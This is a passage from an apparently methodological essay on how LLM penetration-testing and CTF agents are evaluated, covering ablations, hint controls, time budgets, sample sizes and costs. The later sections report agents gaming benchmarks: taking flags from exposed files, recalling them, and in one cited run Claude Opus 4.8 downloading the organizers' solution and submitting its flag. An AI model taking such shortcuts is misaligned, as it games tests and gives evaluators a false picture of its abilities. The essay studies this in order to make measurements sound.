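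Adding the identifier first seems to raise success by 20 percentage points, and the knowledge base then adds 18. In the reverse order, the knowledge base adds 26 to 39 points and the identifier at most 13. The total is 39 points in both cases. The knowledge base also helps agents identify flaws, so its effect overlaps with the identifier's, and the overlap is counted toward whichever is added first.

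It is therefore risky to say that one kind of help accounts for half of a gain when researchers have tried adding help in only one order, as in AgentCyberRange and PentestEval. A fairer split gives each item its average contribution over all possible orders, which game theorists call its Shapley value. Here the identifier gets 10–17 points and the knowledge base gets 22–29. These averages still don't show the overlap, so publishing the whole table is better.

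### Removing two modules from APT-Agent

*APT-Agent* (May 2026) has the complete set of combinations. Its agent runs on GPT-4o and attacks seven services on Metasploitable 2, a practice machine that is vulnerable by design. It has to break in and copy a file. Two of its modules address particular failures:

- The rectifier corrects invented names. GPT-4o often asked for attack modules that do not exist in Metasploit, and the rectifier replaces each invented name with the closest match from a list of 3,253 real ones. In a count of 53 requests, 16 named a module that did not exist, and the rectifier repaired ten of them.
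- The memory is the structured log of commands and outcomes that reduced repeated actions.

The researchers removed each module separately and then both together, with ten runs per service:

| Successful runs out of 70 | With memory | Without memory | Loss from removing memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With rectifier** | 59 | 46 | 13 |
| **Without rectifier** | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| **Loss from removing rectifier** | 9 | 8 | |

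If the modules worked separately, removing both should cost 9 + 13 = 22 runs. It cost 21. The difference is called the interaction:

interaction = both − memory only − rectifier only + neither = 59 − 50 − 46 + 38 = 1.

An interaction near zero means that each module is worth about the same with or without the other. Strong interactions would look quite different, as these invented results show:

| | Both | Memory only | Rectifier only | Neither | Interaction |
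|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 59 | 50 | 46 | 38 | +1 |
| Invented: either module can do the other's job | 59 | 57 | 56 | 20 | −34 |
| Invented: each module is useless alone | 59 | 22 | 21 | 20 | +36 |

In the second row, removing one module at a time would make both look unimportant, although the agent badly needs one of them. In the third row, each module would seem to be worth almost 40 runs if removed from the full agent, but only one or two if added to the bare agent. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the overlap between the identifier and the knowledge base gives an estimated interaction of −7 to −20 percentage points.

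The measured interaction is one run, with a 95% margin of about ±15 runs, so the experiment rules out interactions as strong as the invented ones, but not a moderate interaction in either direction.

It also doesn't settle how the modules' effects combine. If each module multiplies the chance of success, as supplying independent stages does, the agent with neither should succeed in 50 × 46 ÷ 59 = 39 runs. If the losses add up, it should succeed in 37. It succeeded in 38. The two predictions differ much more when the effects are larger. In the earlier three-stage example, supplying reconnaissance adds 8 points and supplying exploitation adds 32, but supplying both adds 72 rather than 40. This is a large interaction in percentage points, even though the stages are independent.

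A crossed design also makes better use of the runs. Of the two versions with memory, the one with the rectifier succeeded in 9 more runs, give or take about 9.5, so the rectifier might have no effect. Across all four versions, agents succeeded in 105 of 140 runs with the rectifier and 88 of 140 without it. That difference of 17 runs, give or take about 15, is probably a real effect.

The two modules account for less than half of the agent's lead over PentestGPT. With the same model, PentestGPT succeeded in 13 of 70 runs, and the agent without either module succeeded in 38. Most of the lead therefore comes from parts of the design that the ablation did not change, or from the researchers limiting PentestGPT to three human interventions.

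*APT-Agent* concludes that reliability depends more on such safeguards than on model scale, but the study's own runs suggest the opposite. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 3 model consistently failed to exploit anything, presumably with both modules in place, whereas GPT-4o succeeded more than half the time without either. A proper test would run each model with every combination of the modules.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

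An example shows how far the ratio rule can go wrong when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy at every stage and half are hard:

| | Reconnaissance succeeds | Exploitation succeeds | Baseline | With reconnaissance supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 80% | 72% | 80% |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 45% | 36.5% | 45% |

The overall ratio is 36.5 ÷ 45 = 0.81, but reconnaissance succeeds only half the time. The mistake comes from averaging before dividing. The rule works within each group, giving 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9 and 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1, which average to the correct 0.5.

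The remedy is to run each task with and without help and compare the results task by task. Hard tasks need many runs, since an agent that succeeds 1% of the time will usually fail 50 times in a row. Grouping similar tasks reduces the number of runs needed. For instance, Liu and colleagues could group their web flaws by the number of interactions needed to reach them.

Pairing also makes small experiments more informative. Suppose an agent solves 16 of 40 tasks without help and 22 with it. If it gained six tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. If it gained 12 and lost six, chance would produce a split at least as uneven about 24% of the time. Both cases have the same totals, so readers can't tell them apart unless the study also reports how many tasks were gained and lost.

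### Hints that reveal more than intended

A hint gives the agent information, but it also shows the agent that there is something to find. Two extra conditions help separate these effects. One uses an empty hint, which resembles the real one in length and tone but contains nothing useful. The other uses a misleading hint, which has the same form but wrong content.

In AgentCyberRange's web track, an empty hint might tell the agent that the application has several flaws, some on pages that are hard to reach. If this hint raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16% to 22%, encouragement could account for six of the 16 percentage points that the real addresses added. A misleading hint would list the addresses of harmless pages. If success fell, the agent must have been acting on the addresses. If it stayed the same, the agent either ignored them or recovered quickly.

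Instructions need such a control too. *CTFusion* tried to measure how much agents rely on remembered solutions by telling D-CIPHER not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute many of the lost solves to remembered or reconstructed solutions.

That may be so, but everything a model knows about security is pre-trained knowledge, so an agent that followed the instruction literally couldn't even use what it knows about how encryption works. The loss might also come from the agent second-guessing itself. An equally strict instruction about something irrelevant would help to test this. The drop could also be chance, since it is 3.9 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 9 if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

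### Budgets that are equal only on paper

Researchers who give every condition the same budget have to choose how to measure it. One Incalmo task can replace dozens of shell commands, so a limit on decisions would favour Incalmo much more than a limit on minutes or money.

The same time limit can also affect some models more than others. In AgentCyberRange's post-exploitation runs without hints, GPT-5.5 used an average of 85 of the permitted 120 minutes and GLM-5.1 used 111, so many of GLM-5.1's runs must have ended at or near the limit. When agents already had the map, naming the weaknesses added only four percentage points for GLM-5.1, compared with 14 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1 may have used the information poorly, or it may have run out of time. Repeating the runs at every hint level with a longer limit would distinguish these explanations.

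*APT-Agent* reports that copying the file from one service took 52 iterations on average without memory and three with it, but also that every stage had a limit of 30. Either one of these numbers is wrong or the version without memory had a higher limit. If it had a higher limit, the ablation probably understates the value of memory.

### How the agent got the flag

A captured flag does not prove that the agent carried out the attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) examined 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four CTF benchmarks. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ran in the D-CIPHER scaffold with a limit of $3 per attempt. Two language-model judges reconstructed each run from its log and looked for the first action that exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. One of the judges, Opus 4.8, was also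 one of the six models tested.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After an attack that the log shows | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in its reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read directly from the target without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

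The last three rows make up the 16.2% that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. This share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench, a widely used set of competition challenges. Counting only flags with a demonstrated attack lowers the models' scores by 17 to 23 percentage points and changes their ranking.

That correction overstates cheating, because working out a flag by reasoning is a legitimate way to solve a cryptography puzzle. Directly exposed flags are more ambiguous, since reading the right file may be the whole solution to a very easy challenge. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers cannot always tell a shortcut from an exploit on such tasks. Security researchers who judged 92 of the runs without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated ones.

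Shortcuts do not always distort a comparison. Suppose an agent solves 10 of 100 tasks by a real attack and gets another five flags by reading exposed files. With help, it solves 20 by a real attack and still gets the same five flags from exposed files. The total rises from 15 to 25, so the measured effect of ten tasks is correct. But the ratio rule now gives 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 instead of 0.5, because it counts the exposed flags as real attacks.

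A jump in success can mislead when the added help also makes shortcuts easier. *CTFusion* gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its success rate on old competition challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Across 180 challenges and three models from 2024 and 2025, solves rose from 68 to 130. The logs contain 71 cheating attempts, 63 of which involved copying the flag from an outside source. If most of these succeeded on challenges the agent could not otherwise solve, they account for nearly all of the 62 additional solves.

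Extra time can have the same effect. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages analysing a program from a 2023 competition. It then noted that the task was complex and publicly known, searched for it by name, downloaded the organizers' solution and submitted the flag from it. With a limit of 35 messages, the run would have failed. A researcher comparing this limit with a longer one would have attributed the difference to persistence.

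Agents cannot recall or look up solutions to unpublished challenges. *CTFusion* obtains such challenges by entering agents in live competitions. The success rate there was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the old challenges, though some of that gap may exist because the live challenges were harder. More importantly, new challenges do not prevent exposed flags, which were almost nine times as common in Milner and colleagues' data as recall and lookup combined.

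To catch those, researchers have to read the logs of successful runs in order. Milner and colleagues tried a shortcut, a keyword search on the command that first produced the flag, but it marked 28% of the genuine attacks and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it could not tell them apart. Although logs are often poor evidence of why an agent failed, they show much more reliably whether it attacked the target before it had the flag.

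### Small samples

Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials on the Equifax network, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5–85% for its true success rate. The interval leaves out rates that would make this result too unlikely. At a true rate of 5.3%, two or more successes in five trials would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 85.3%, two or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. These trials therefore cannot distinguish a model that almost always fails from one that usually succeeds. With the same 40% success rate in 50 trials, the interval would shrink to about 26–55%.

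More trials on one network don't show whether a result holds on others. *APT-Agent* ran 70 trials per version, but on only seven services, all on the same practice machine and all with known attacks in Metasploit. The rectifier might help much less on a target for which Metasploit has no suitable module. Fifty tasks with two runs each usually support a general claim better than five tasks with 20 runs each.

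### What the controls cost

Suppose an experiment has 40 tasks and five runs per task, or 200 runs for each condition. These are the extra costs of the main controls:

| Control | Rival explanation it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed design for two kinds of help | The effect depends on the order or on the other kind of help | 200 runs more than a nested design |
| Empty hint | Any hint would have made the agent try harder | 200 runs |
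| Misleading hint | The agent did not use the content of the hint | 200 runs |
| Paired tasks | The tasks differ in difficulty | None, if researchers publish results for each task |
| Equal budgets | Extra time or attempts caused the gain | None |
| Unpublished challenges | The agent recalled or looked up the solution | Writing 40 challenges, or entering live competitions |
| Checking the logs of successful runs | The agent got the flag without an attack | Two model judges, plus human review of a sample |

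Crossed designs become expensive when there are many parts. Researchers could in principle replace each of Incalmo's five task agents and three services separately. Testing every combination would require 2⁸ = 256 versions, or 12,800 trials if each version ran five times on each of ten networks. Singer and colleagues put the maximum at about $15 and 75 minutes per trial, so the full set could cost up to about $192,000 and take almost two years if the trials ran one after another.

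A fractional factorial design is cheaper because it tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. Sixteen versions are enough to estimate the effect of each of the eight parts without confusing it with an interaction between any two of them. Testing them would take 800 runs, at most $12,000 and about six weeks. This design could not fully separate the pairwise interactions from one another, but researchers could follow up on the largest with a small crossed experiment.
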